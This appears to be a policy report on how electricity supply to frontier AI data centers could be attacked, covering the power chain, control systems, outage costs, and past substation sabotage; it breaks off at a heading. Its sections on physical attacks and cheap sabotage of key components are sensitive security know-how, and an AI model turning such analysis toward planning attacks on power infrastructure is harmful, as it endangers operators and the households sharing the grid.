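# Electrical supply infrastructure as an attack surface for frontier AI labs

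## How a frontier AI data center gets its electricity, and who controls it

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They train their models in data centers on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips working together, then use similar chips in data centers to run the finished models and answer users' requests (inference). *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a traditional data center usually draws less than 30 megawatts (MW), while a large AI site may draw hundreds of megawatts or even gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). The seven US campuses of Stargate, the building program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, have a total planned capacity of more than 9 GW. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the sites by the research group Epoch AI, compares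 that with New York City's peak demand. Grid regulators now use the term "computational load" for data centers and similar large computing users of electricity.

A system's attack surface is every point at which an attacker could affect it. A frontier lab's attack surface includes a lot of heavy electrical equipment, most of which the lab does not own.

### From the transmission line to the chip

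Power is voltage multiplied by current, and the heat that a wire wastes rises with the square of the current. Utilities therefore move electricity over long distances at high voltage and low current, and the voltage has to come down before a chip can use the power. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI data center's power supply as a cascade in which voltage falls and current rises, from thousands of volts at the grid to less than one volt at the chip.

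A data center's electricity comes from the bulk power system, the large power plants and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. A data center of a few megawatts can connect to local distribution lines, for instance at 13.2 or 34.5 kilovolts. Mohammadi and colleagues say that one needing more than 100 MW should connect directly to the transmission grid, for which utilities have no standard connection voltage. The customer joins the utility's network at the point of interconnection.

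The first drop in voltage happens at a substation, a fenced yard of transformers, breakers and measuring equipment. Its main component is the large power transformer, a custom-built unit that changes voltage between the transmission grid and a big user or local network. The transformer's lead time, the wait between order and delivery, can be years. Power then passes through switchgear, the breakers and switches that connect, isolate and protect electrical circuits. When a fault sends too much current down a cable, a protective relay detects it and triggers a breaker to open. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the same path and notes that switchgear also connects the power sources on sites that have several.

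More transformers lower the voltage to about 480 volts for distribution to the computers and the cooling plant. The computers' share then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which consists of a converter from alternating to direct current, a battery, and a converter back to alternating current. When the supply fails, the battery carries the load for seconds to minutes until backup generators, usually diesel, start up and take over. In a standby UPS, power bypasses the converters and battery until there is a problem with the supply. In an online UPS, power always flows through both converters, which wastes a little energy but shields the computers from disturbances on the grid.

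Power distribution units divide the supply among the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies in each rack feed a shared metal bar, conventionally at 48 volts of direct current, and regulators on the circuit boards make the last step down to the chip's voltage. Each conversion loses some energy as heat. Mughees and colleagues give losses of 2 to 3 percent in the site's distribution, 2 to 4 percent in the UPS, 4 to 6 percent in the rack supplies and 8 to 12 percent in the board regulators, for a combined loss of roughly 15 to 23 percent. The cooling plant has to remove this heat as well as the heat from the chips. Chips without cooling must slow down or stop, so the pumps and chillers are in practice part of the power supply too.

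Parts of this chain are about to change. One rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system consumes 190 to 230 kilowatts, and designers are working toward one-megawatt racks. Song and colleagues point out that a one-megawatt rack at 48 volts needs about 20,000 amperes, which makes the metalwork inside the rack extremely hard to design. Manufacturers are moving to 800 volts of direct current, which cuts the current to 1,250 amperes. Song and colleagues also expect a move to solid-state transformers, which replace one bulky iron core with banks of electronic converters and much smaller transformers. These changes mostly concern copper and floor space, but they also affect security. A coil around an iron core changes voltage without any software, while an electronic converter relies on firmware, the built-in software that controls a device's hardware, so more of the path between the grid and the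 chip will depend on code as the new designs spread.

### The control layer

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, generators and cooling systems. OT devices may stay in service for decades and run around the clock, and a mistake in one can break a machine or hurt someone, so operators change them slowly and install security updates less often than they would on office computers.

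The utility's dispatchers monitor the network from a control room through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects readings from substations and sends commands back. Dispatchers can use it to open or close a breaker many miles away. In much of the United States, a regional grid operator, such as ERCOT in Texas, balances generation against demand across its region and can require some users to reduce their consumption.

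The data center has its own OT. Controllers on the switchgear move the load between the grid, the batteries and the generators, and a building management system runs the pumps and chillers. Much of this equipment acts faster than a person could. After a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load switched to backup supplies without any request from the utility. Mughees and colleagues attribute the switch to customer-side protection equipment.

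The data center's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) used to operate behind the meter, largely separate from the grid run by the utility. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a newer grid-interactive UPS that has a communication link to the utility or the electricity market. It can respond to an external command by shifting some of the load (a quarter, in their example) or all of it onto its batteries, and it can send power back to the grid where the rules allow. The economic case is good because UPS batteries otherwise sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. But the link also means that a device installed to protect the computers responds to signals from outside the building.

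Equipment manufacturers can also have remote access to a data center's machines. Manufacturers of UPS units, generators, turbines and chillers commonly sell service contracts under which the machines report their condition to the manufacturer. Some contracts also let the manufacturer's engineers connect remotely to diagnose faults or install firmware. These arrangements speed up repairs, but they make the site's security depend partly on the manufacturer's.

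Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board with its own firmware and network connection. It keeps working when the server is off. Administrators use these controllers to switch servers on and off, limit their power and read their temperatures, for thousands of servers at a time. Organizations usually classify the controllers as IT rather than operational technology (OT), although they affect how much electricity the server hall draws.

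Carnegie Mellon University, in a commentary on a paper about the grid's supply chain, agrees that vulnerability is concentrated in "the digitally active control layers", which include these computers, rather than in the heavy equipment they control. It also warns that treating every component as an emergency would paralyze construction. This view seems right for intrusion and tampering, but it is less useful for sabotage, because good controls can't restore a wrecked transformer.

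### Three ways to supply a campus

RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of power project for AI by where the equipment sits relative to the utility's meter. Front-of-the-meter projects feed the public grid, and the campus buys power through its grid connection. Behind-the-meter projects generate or store power on the customer's side of that connection. Off-grid supply is usually called bridge power because it typically runs a site until a permanent supply is ready.

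The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, combines a grid connection with on-site power. Its developer, Crusoe (2025), announced eight buildings with a total capacity of 1.2 GW and a grid interconnection of the same size. The energy company Lancium provides the interconnection and plans to add large batteries and solar power behind the meter. Crusoe also announced natural gas turbines for backup. Cleanview's project profile, *Stargate Abilene*, puts the turbines' initial capacity at 360 MW, based on permit documents, and their completion in January 2026, based on satellite images. Epoch AI estimates that about four of the eight buildings were running by April 2026, drawing about 0.6 GW.

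Accounts differ on what the turbines are for. Crusoe called them backup in March 2025, but in April 2026 Epoch AI described the current supply as a mix of grid power and on-site gas. Cleanview suggests that the turbines may power training until the full grid connection is available and then become backup, which would reconcile the two accounts. This is a sensible guess, as is Cleanview's idea that most or all of the 29 turbines Crusoe has ordered from GE Vernova, nearly 1 GW in total, will go to Abilene. Crusoe has not announced where it will put them. The distinction between backup and daily supply matters for security wherever operators use on-site gas, because a campus that loses a plant carrying its daily load must cut work or find power elsewhere, whereas it can keep computing that day without a reserve plant.

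xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis is a plainer case of bridge power. It had only 8 MW of grid supply when it opened in July 2024, as Tom's Hardware reported, against an estimated 155 MW for its 100,000 chips. Portable generators made up much of the difference. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, raised the existing substation to 50 MW over that summer, but for the first 150 MW that xAI wanted it had to schedule a new substation, at xAI's expense, according to Fortune (2025). When that power arrived, xAI set about removing roughly half the generators and kept the others for the site's second phase, Tom's Hardware wrote later. For its later data centers the company also sought permanent plant of its own, and in March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 gas turbines with a combined capacity of up to 1.2 GW, as Oladimeji (2026) reported.

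Off-grid supply can also be planned as permanent. At Stargate Frontier, a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, VoltaGrid will build and operate a gas plant with no grid connection, according to Cleanview. VoltaGrid's first permit covered 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. In November 2026 Texas granted a replacement permit covering 620 gas engines and 2,582 MW, Thomas (2026) reported in Cleanview's newsletter. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers. Much of that may never be built (OpenAI dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 GW), but the plans show a clear move toward dedicated gas power.

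None of the three arrangements is safest in every respect. A grid connection exposes a campus to problems on distant lines and in distant control rooms, but it also provides many power plants, experienced repair crews and a regulated security program. On-site generation shortens the electrical path and removes that exposure, but the campus then depends on a gas pipeline, a turbine manufacturer and a data center company that has to learn to run a power station. Bridge power has the same dependencies, and operators assemble it in a hurry.

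### Who owns and secures each stage

At Abilene the work divides roughly as follows, going by Crusoe, Cleanview and Epoch AI.

| Stage | Usual owner | Company responsible at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage lines | Utility | Utilities on the ERCOT grid |
| Grid interconnection | Utility and campus developer | Lancium, on the campus side |
| On-site gas generation | Data center operator or a power company | Crusoe |
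| Buildings, switchgear, UPS, cooling | Data center operator | Crusoe |
| Servers | Cloud company, sometimes the lab | Oracle |
| Training and inference | Lab | OpenAI |

Equipment vendors are not in the table because they seldom own anything on the site after the sale, but they design the hardware, write its firmware and often maintain it. At Abilene, GE Vernova and Caterpillar's Solar Turbines supplied the gas turbines.

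Each party is mostly responsible for securing what it owns. In a sample risk register from HSToday's *Interdependency*, an article on the links between data centers and utilities, the utility owns the risk of any physical or digital attack on its equipment, even when a data center would suffer the loss. The data center likewise owns the risk of an attack on its site, even when the grid would suffer. The register gives illustrative ratings, with a cyberattack on a utility as the most likely of its four cases and a physical attack on a data center as the least likely, noting that there are no data points for the latter. Many larger utilities staff a security operations center around the clock, and those that own or operate parts of the bulk power system must follow NERC CIP, the mandatory North American security standards. But *Interdependency* also says that neither industry fully understands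 the other's vulnerabilities.

A lab can be several contracts removed from the companies that control its electrical equipment. At Abilene, OpenAI uses machines owned by Oracle, which leases the facility from Crusoe, which holds the site under a ground lease. If OpenAI's security staff wanted a log of everyone who connects remotely to a UPS, they would have to ask Oracle to ask Crusoe, which might have to ask the manufacturer. At each step, the answer would depend on the existing contract, and companies rarely publish such terms. For the utility's own substations and lines, a lab may have no contract to invoke.

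Some labs have more control over the electrical equipment. Google DeepMind's parent company builds many of its own data centers, and xAI paid for a substation and obtained a permit for its own turbines. But even xAI had to wait for the Memphis utility to schedule the construction.

### What an attack on power can achieve, and who might attempt one

Security engineers classify harm by three objectives. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something, integrity that only authorized people can change it, and availability that it works when its users need it. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, breaches confidentiality. Someone who secretly alters those weights breaches integrity. Attacks on the power supply mostly threaten availability, because cutting the electricity to a hall does not copy or change the weights. It stops inference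 for the users that hall serves and forces a training run to resume from its last saved state, called a checkpoint. If equipment burns, the interruption lasts until the equipment is repaired.

There are exceptions. An intruder who controls a server's management controller already has a foothold in the server and might reach its data from there. False readings in the OT are an integrity failure even before anything switches off. Accurate readings can also leak information, though far less than the theft of a model would. Mughees and colleagues show power measurements with repeated dips during training and irregular bursts during inference, so a person who can see a hall's load in enough detail could probably guess which is under way.

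Possible attackers differ in means and motive. RAND's five Security Levels for AI (SL1 to SL5) rank defenses by the opponent they should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. States can afford years of preparation, and Krejsa (2025), a former US cyber official, told Congress that China views the American grid as a strategic target. States can also pressure their manufacturers to withhold parts, which requires no break-in. Criminal groups want ransom, and their leverage grows with every hour a data center is down. Violent extremists have repeatedly targeted substations. HSToday describes a 2023 plot in the Baltimore area that ended in arrests, and another plot for which a Tennessee man with white supremacist affiliations was convicted. A customer who rents computing time could run a workload designed to strain the data center's power equipment. Insiders already have keys or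 passwords, and at a campus like Abilene they work for at least five companies.

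## What a power outage costs training and inference

When a data center loses its electrical supply, automatic equipment goes through a series of fallbacks, and the lab's loss depends on how many of them work. A server's own power supply stores enough energy to run it for a small fraction of a second. After that, batteries or generators have to provide the electricity, or the computing jobs have to move to another site.

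### Batteries, then generators

In a conventional data center, the UPS takes over the load within milliseconds, but its batteries only have to last until the generators start. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how substation failures could spread to internet infrastructure, puts their runtime at 5 to 10 minutes, or 15 at the extreme. Some sites instead use a diesel rotary UPS, in which a heavy spinning mass can supply power for 10 to 30 seconds while a diesel engine starts. That leaves little time for a second attempt to start the engine.

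The industry's main design standard sorts data centers into four tiers and requires every tier to store enough fuel to run its generators for 12 hours at full load. Higher tiers need more duplicate equipment but no more hours of fuel. To run longer, a site needs deliveries by tanker truck. Uptime Institute (2026), which publishes the standard, warns that a major grid failure can delay them.

| Layer | How long it lasts | Source |
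|---|---|---|
| UPS batteries | 5 to 10 minutes, 15 at the extreme | *SPARC* |
| Diesel rotary UPS | 10 to 30 seconds | *SPARC* |
| Large site battery | About 1 to 4 hours | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Generators on stored fuel | At least 12 hours under the standard; 48 hours at most at one hyperscale operator | *SPARC* |
| Refueled generators | As long as deliveries arrive | *SPARC* |

Backup power often works. ITLDC's *Utility Power Disturbance* (2025) describes a disturbance at a Barcelona data center on 26 October 2025, when every customer was switched automatically to generators with more than 30 hours of fuel. ITLDC, a hosting company with servers there, saw no effect on its customers. Such events rarely make the news, so a list of known outages exaggerates how often backup fails.

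If backup power can't supply the whole site, controllers or staff shed load, switching off less important equipment to keep the rest running. Training is the natural thing to cut first because it can resume later. Storage, networks and cooling should be shut off last.

Some AI sites leave much of their load without backup by design. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta has 636 MW of computing equipment, which OpenAI probably uses. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the local grid is reliable enough for the company to leave out on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for the GPUs. Microsoft describes the site as capable of "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning power 99.99 percent of the time (all but about 53 minutes a year) for the price of 99.9 percent (all but nearly nine hours). Microsoft's statement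 covers only the GPUs, so the storage that holds checkpoints may well have ordinary backup. Abilene may also have only partial backup. If its first 360 MW of gas turbines serve as backup, they could carry less than a third of the planned 1.2 GW.

There is a decent economic argument for accepting some downtime. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) models campuses that generate their own power and values each idle GPU-hour at its rental price of $2.40. For solar and battery systems, raising uptime from 90 to 99 percent paid for itself in every US climate zone except Seattle's, but the value of the computing alone did not justify going to 99.9 percent in any zone. A company that accepts a few days without power each year may therefore be budgeting sensibly, at least for ordinary faults. An attack, however, could cause a much longer outage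 than those faults do on average. One day without power equals the total downtime that a 99.99 percent uptime target allows over 27 years.

### Three accidents in 2026

The best-documented recent failure happened at a London data center on 20 October 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026). The site houses one of the three zones in Google's London region, which are groups of machines meant to fail independently. It normally has two main utility feeds, but one was out of service for repairs when an underground cable outside the site failed and cut off the other. The UPS batteries carried the load for several minutes, as designed. The generators never started, because the control logic counted the disconnected feed as a healthy supply and sent no start signal. A standby controller ran the same logic, so it sent no signal either. The batteries ran out before staff switched the site to a third utility connection.

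The servers lost power at 7:00, and power returned to the halls 80 minutes later, at 8:20. Most customers' work was not running normally until 13:08, nearly five hours after that. Much of the delay came from storage devices, which had stopped without an orderly shutdown. Engineers kept other services off while the devices recovered, to avoid losing data. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the outage affected banks, courts, hospitals and the Royal Mail. Google has since corrected the control logic, tested the generators under the site's full critical load and had staff practice the emergency procedure twice every shift, including starting the generators by hand before the batteries run out.

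Nebius, which rents out AI computing, had a similar accident on 10 March 2026. Its *Incident post-mortem analysis* describes a temporary power arrangement for planned maintenance, a UPS that ran down partway through, and several more interruptions over the following hours. Several short interruptions can be worse for training than one long one, since each may force a restart.

A brief electrical fault can cause a long outage. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop at a Dutch data center, followed by the opening of a utility breaker, led to a cooling failure. Google Cloud (2026) reports that three of its specialized services there were interrupted for 14 hours and 55 minutes. Estimates of the harm from an attack on the grid should therefore account for the data center's recovery time, which may have little to do with the grid's.

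### What a stopped training run loses

A large training run is easy to stop. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood et al., 2026) explains that tens of thousands of GPUs work in lockstep, with each chip regularly waiting for results from the others. If one hall loses power, the chips in the other halls sit idle, even if they still have power.

Checkpoints limit how much training progress a power outage destroys. A checkpoint contains the model's weights, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust them, and a record of how far the run has got through its data. The software writes one to storage at regular intervals. After a failure, the run loads the latest checkpoint and repeats any work done since it was saved.

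A failure can come at any time between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work. The run also loses the time it takes to restart. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but saving takes time too. Let S be the time to save a checkpoint, T the interval between checkpoints, R the restart time and M the mean time between failures. The share of time lost, leaving aside the outage itself, is then roughly

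S/T + (T/2 + R)/M

As the interval T grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when T = √(2 × S × M), a result known as Young's formula. The restart time does not appear in the formula because a restart takes the same time whatever the interval.

Suppose saving takes one minute and a failure stops the run every seven and a half hours, or 450 minutes. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 450), which is 30 minutes. Saving then takes 3.3 percent of the time, and repeated work averages 15 minutes per failure, another 3.3 percent. A 15-minute restart adds 3.3 percent more, for a total of 10 percent. The exact interval matters little, since halving or doubling it raises the share of time spent saving and repeating work only from 6.7 to 8.3 percent.

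Faulty chips, cables and software cause nearly all the stops in a run like this, so the run already saves its work every half hour. Those saves also limit how much work a power failure can destroy. Adding one power failure a month would shorten the best interval between saves by about nine seconds. By this arithmetic, each power failure wastes half an hour of training on top of the outage itself.

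That figure understates the losses from a blackout, though. The example assumes a 15-minute restart, which might be reasonable after a single server fails. After a whole hall loses power, staff must bring back cooling, networks and storage before the run can restart, and the London incident suggests that this can take hours. If the restart takes five hours, the 15 minutes of repeated work add little to the delay. A blackout can also erase recent checkpoints, because some training systems keep most checkpoints only in the servers' memory and copy few to disk.

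If the power monitoring system can alert the training software, five minutes of battery power is enough for a final one-minute checkpoint and an orderly shutdown. This would avoid repeating the work done since the previous checkpoint and might also avoid a long recovery of the storage devices. Operators who leave the GPUs without a UPS give up this option unless another battery on the site can supply the power.

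A fire that destroyed the only copies of a run's checkpoints could erase months of work, rather than the minutes the formula estimates. Regularly copying some checkpoints to a distant site costs little compared with redoing that work.

### Why users notice immediately

Inference consists of separate requests rather than one long run. Software assigns each request to a group of chips that already have the model in memory, and those chips also hold the temporary data for the answer in progress. If they lose power, the answer stops partway and the user gets an error.

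When an outage interrupts inference, little work is lost because users can resend their requests. But the lab can't make up the lost service later. A training run that stops for a day finishes roughly a day late, whereas a hospital that needed an answer in the morning may have no use for it by the afternoon.

Traffic can move to another site within seconds or minutes if that site has the same model loaded, can reach the user's data and has spare chips. The spare chips are usually the hardest requirement to meet. If a lab has N equal sites and wants to be able to lose any one without losing service, it can normally use at most (N − 1)/N of its total capacity. That is half with two sites, two-thirds with three and 90 percent with ten. Spreading inference across more sites therefore reduces the share of capacity the lab must hold in reserve. Inference is also easier to spread than training.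 Bashir and colleagues put the number of inference sites in the hundreds and the number of training sites at a few dozen.

In London, automatic redirection began nine minutes after the servers lost power. The extra work overloaded the two neighboring zones, which still had electricity, and customers who had nothing running in the failed zone began to see errors. An earlier version of the Google Cloud report lists Vertex AI Prediction, a service for running AI models, among the affected products. Another service, Apigee X, was supposed to withstand the loss of any one zone by keeping copies of its data in all three. A scheduling mistake had put two of the three copies in the zone that failed, and the service returned errors for 7 hours and 19 minutes. Google's Bigtable database moved customers to other zones as intended if they had already set up copies there.

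A lab can also free up chips by pausing its own training. Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites to switch between kinds of AI work, so this is possible in principle. Pausing delays a training run instead of interrupting service to users, and training tolerates interruption better. But the lab would have to decide in advance which runs to pause and keep a copy of the model ready on those machines.

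### The price of an idle gigawatt

An outage mostly wastes money that the owner has already spent on chips and buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware. Its figures for Fairwater Atlanta, $24.1 billion for 636 MW, work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt. At a round $40 billion, written off evenly over five years, a one-gigawatt site costs $8 billion a year, or about $22 million a day, whether or not it computes anything.

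At that rate, a six-hour outage wastes $5.5 million, a tolerable expense for a company that can afford such a site. A six-month outage wastes $4 billion, a tenth of the whole investment. An attack that destroys equipment with a long lead time is therefore far more costly than one that only cuts power until someone closes a breaker, even if both begin with the same blackout.

Other methods give figures of the same order. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* adds electricity, staff and the cost of capital, spreads the building's cost over a longer life, and arrives at $8.5 million per megawatt per year, or $23 million a day for a gigawatt. The daily figure rises to about $36 million if the computing hardware lasts three years and falls to about $19 million if it lasts seven.

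The estimate is higher if the lost computing is valued at its market rental price. At the $2.40 per GPU-hour that Newkirk and colleagues use, 100,000 idle GPUs represent $5.8 million a day in lost rental value. Their model gives a site of that size a design load of 131 MW, so the loss for a gigawatt site would be about $44 million a day. The price is for H100 chips, which are no longer the newest, but the result suggests that $22 million is a cautious estimate.

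The $22 million excludes repairs, refunds to customers and the customers' own losses, which can be much larger than the data center's. Haranas cites an estimate by the software company New Relic that a high-impact outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average, and a cloud failure can hit thousands of businesses at once. The $22 million also excludes the cost of delay. A lab that lost its main training site for six months could fall a generation of models behind its competitors, and its chips would be half a year older when the power came back.

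The estimate also omits some factors that could reduce the loss. An idle site buys less electricity, which at Epoch AI's assumed price and usage would save about $1.6 million a day. Insurance may pay for part of the loss. During a six-month outage, the owner could also move servers to another building if it could find one with enough power and cooling, but AI companies are short of such buildings.

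### How far each defense reaches

Batteries work well for short outages but are of little use in long ones. UPS batteries last minutes, and a large site battery can add one to four hours. Mughees and colleagues recommend using the UPS for the first disturbance and the site battery, together with the generators, for the longer load. Newkirk and colleagues use a standard battery installation that delivers 60 MW for four hours. A one-gigawatt site would need 17 of these to run for four hours and 700 to run for a week.

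Backup batteries must be charged when an outage begins, so operators who also use them to support the grid need to hold back a fixed reserve. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in AI power demand are causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out early.

Diesel generators can power a site for roughly half a day to two days, or longer if trucks can deliver more fuel. Gas-fired generation behind the meter can run for weeks or months without the grid. It may even keep a campus working if it loses the transformer that connects it to the utility, provided the plant's connection to the site's own switchgear is undamaged. In a long outage, no other defense can keep the site itself running at full power, though the plant must be big enough to carry the whole load.

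But a gas-powered campus depends on a turbine manufacturer and a pipeline, and usually stores no fuel on site. Some pipelines use electric compressors, so a grid failure can also interrupt the gas supply. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new turbines, which would make a lost turbine very hard to replace. Their model of an off-grid gas campus includes enough diesel backup to power the site during maintenance and breakdowns.

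The 620 permitted gas engines at the Shackelford County site average about 4 MW each, so losing one would barely reduce the site's power, but all of them could stop if they share a fuel supply. A campus with both a grid connection and a gas plant is safer than one with either alone, because the two can fail for different reasons.

Solar panels with batteries avoid the fuel problem. Newkirk and colleagues found them the cheapest of the options they compared in 85 percent of US locations, after counting the value of opening sooner. But they are vulnerable to bad weather, and the worst five-day stretch of low sunlight largely determines their cost. A system that meets the full load in 99 percent of hours still leaves the site short of power for about 88 hours a year.

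Spare computing capacity is the best protection for inference, and it works for outages of any length. But leaving the chips idle is expensive. A one-gigawatt reserve would waste the same $22 million every day, even though outages at other sites are rare. In practice, a lab's reserve is the machines running its less urgent work, such as research experiments, which it can interrupt when users need the capacity. That may be enough for an outage of hours or days, but a six-month outage would mean cancelling much of the research.

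Companies are already building networks to train models across several sites, which could keep a run going through a long outage at one of them. Microsoft writes in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that training a model now requires "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". The company presents the links between its Fairwater sites mainly as a way around the power and space limits of a single location. Whether they also protect a run against the loss of a site depends on the training software.

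Spreading a training run across sites that work in lockstep makes interruptions more frequent. If each of four sites has a power failure once every 1,000 days, a run that needs all four will stop every 250 days on average. But spreading the run out can shorten the delay after a failure, if the software can resume on the three surviving sites from a checkpoint stored at one of them. A run with 90 days left would then finish in about 120 days, instead of waiting six months for a repair. Without that ability, one failed site could stop all four.

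A second campus offers little protection against an outage if it shares a substation with the first. Campuses as far apart as those in Georgia and Wisconsin should not both lose power because of one storm or one damaged substation. Haranas reports that after wartime drone strikes disrupted power at several Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026, customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites. A frontier training run is much harder to move because few other sites have enough chips and power for it, and those sites are usually busy.

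## Physical attacks on substations and on-site power equipment

A six-month outage at a one-gigawatt site would waste about $4 billion. In April 2025, the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI estimated in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for more than six months.

### The Gladstone investigation

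Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 people over a year-long investigation, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI lab researchers and data center executives. But their finding about physical attack comes mainly from one visit. In November 2024 they joined a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals to assess the security of a data center that housed AI clusters for one of the largest cloud companies. The introduction to their report mentions visits to "data centers", but the chapter on physical security describes only one. Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, also describes only one.

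The headline numbers come from separate remarks. One special forces operator judged that a strike on a key component would cost less than $20,000, provided the attacker already had the necessary parts. The authors then asked the site's head of security how long recovery would take, and he answered, "A year? Six months at least." The $30,000 figure comes from a footnote about another attack the team identified.

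Harris and Harris withheld the name of the component, the method, and most of what the head of security said next, explaining that their sources asked them not to share such details. They say an unredacted version circulated inside the Trump White House. The redactions are sensible, but they leave outsiders unable to tell whether the component is part of the power supply. The claim is therefore evidence about sabotage of data centers in general, and only possibly about electrical equipment.

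The estimate is also untested opinion from unnamed experts. The head of security knew his site and had no obvious reason to make it sound fragile, which makes the estimate more credible, but a quick answer to a visitor's question is less reliable than a repair plan. The price seems to cover only equipment. An attacker would also have to pay for people and planning, and would risk capture.

The precise figures are unreliable, but the damage would probably still cost far more than the attack. A $2 billion site written off evenly over five years costs its owner $200 million for each half-year it sits idle, which is 10,000 times the lower figure for the attacker's budget. Even if the attack cost ten times as much and the outage lasted only a month, the owner would lose about $33 million to a $200,000 attack, a ratio of more than 150 to 1.

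One operator told Harris and Harris that simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. If so, the weakness in 2024 was largely due to neglect, and some companies may have fixed it since. One reason they give for the neglect is that the industry has no consistent security framework, so requirements usually come from a data center's contracts with its users. A lab that wants the additions may have to ask for them in its lease.

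Perrigo also reports that the authors had heard of an earlier attack on a specific component at a similar data center, which would have shut the site for months if it had succeeded. This remains hearsay, because neither the date nor the attacker is public and nobody in the article independently confirms the claim. Perrigo quotes OpenAI and an outside expert, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, but both were discussing the theft of models and trade secrets.

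### Attacks on the grid

Attacks on power grids leave a better public record, since utilities count the customers who lose supply and announce when it returns.

| Attack | Who lost power | Time to recover | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf substation, California, April 2013 | Very few customers | 27 days to repair the substation | None |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | About 45,000 customers | About four days | None |
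| Supply to Tesla's factory near Berlin, March 2024 | Tesla, other companies, a clinic and homes | Almost a week of lost car production | Opposition to Tesla |
| South-east Berlin, September 2025 | About 50,000 customers | About 60 hours | Opposition to technology and arms companies |
| South-west Berlin, January 2026 | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | Four days | Opposition to fossil fuels and to energy-hungry technology, including AI |

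The effect of a substation attack depends heavily on the surrounding network, as the two American cases show. At Metcalf, near San Jose, attackers hit 17 large transformers and caused more than $15 million of damage, but the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. The Moore County attackers damaged two substations in an area with fewer alternative routes, and the outage affected the whole county. A data center campus with its own substation could be in either position. If it has a second, separate connection, losing the first may have little effect, but if it has none, it must rely on its own generation until the repair is finished.

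Repairs in Berlin took only days because the arsonists burned cables, which crews can bypass or join. Crews cannot patch a destroyed large power transformer this way. Stromnetz Berlin's *2. Update* (2025), from the city's grid operator, reports that just under half of the customers who lost power in the September attack had it back by that evening. The rest waited for a temporary connection between two lines, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *5. Update / End of power outage in Berlin-Johannisthal* (2025). The January outage also ended with a temporary repair, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. DW (2026) reported that about 24,700 households and 1,120 businesses were still without power on the fourth day.

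Of the five attacks, the one on Tesla's power supply most resembles an attack on a data center, because the target was a single large industrial customer and the damage was outside its fence. Production stopped for almost a week, according to heise online's *Vulkangruppe claims responsibility for Berlin power outage*. A parliamentary question in the Bundestag (2026) cites Tesla's estimate of several hundred million euros in damage. For comparison, a one-gigawatt data center idle for a week would waste about $150 million, at $22 million a day.

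Of the five attacks, only the one in January 2026 is known to have a claim of responsibility that singles out AI's demand for energy and calls for attacks on data centers. The far-left group Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), which also claimed the Tesla attack, issued the statement. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026) quotes the statement, in which the group condemns "energy-guzzling" technologies and urges readers to sabotage power grids, data centers and the chip industry. OSW says the authorities confirmed the statement as authentic, and federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation.

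AI has therefore become a stated motive for a successful attack on a power grid, though it was one grievance among many. In the same statement, the group called for sabotage of villas, yachts and golf courses. Most of the victims were households, and 74 care homes also lost power. The group apologized to poorer residents and later wrote that it would have chosen a warmer time of year if it had known the consequences. People who say they founded the original Volcano Group in 2011 then published a statement rejecting the attack.

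The September 2025 claim, which anonymous anarchists posted online, presented the blackout as an attack on a technology park and its military suppliers. Such claims are weak evidence of who was responsible. In Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Inhaltsprotokoll* (2025), the minutes of a state parliament committee, the Green legislator Gollaleh Ahmadi recalled a wave of sabotage against more than 160 cars in late 2024. The stickers claiming responsibility turned out to be part of a disinformation campaign run from abroad. A foreign state attacking a data center's power supply could likewise leave an environmental manifesto.

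### Strikes on data centers in 2026

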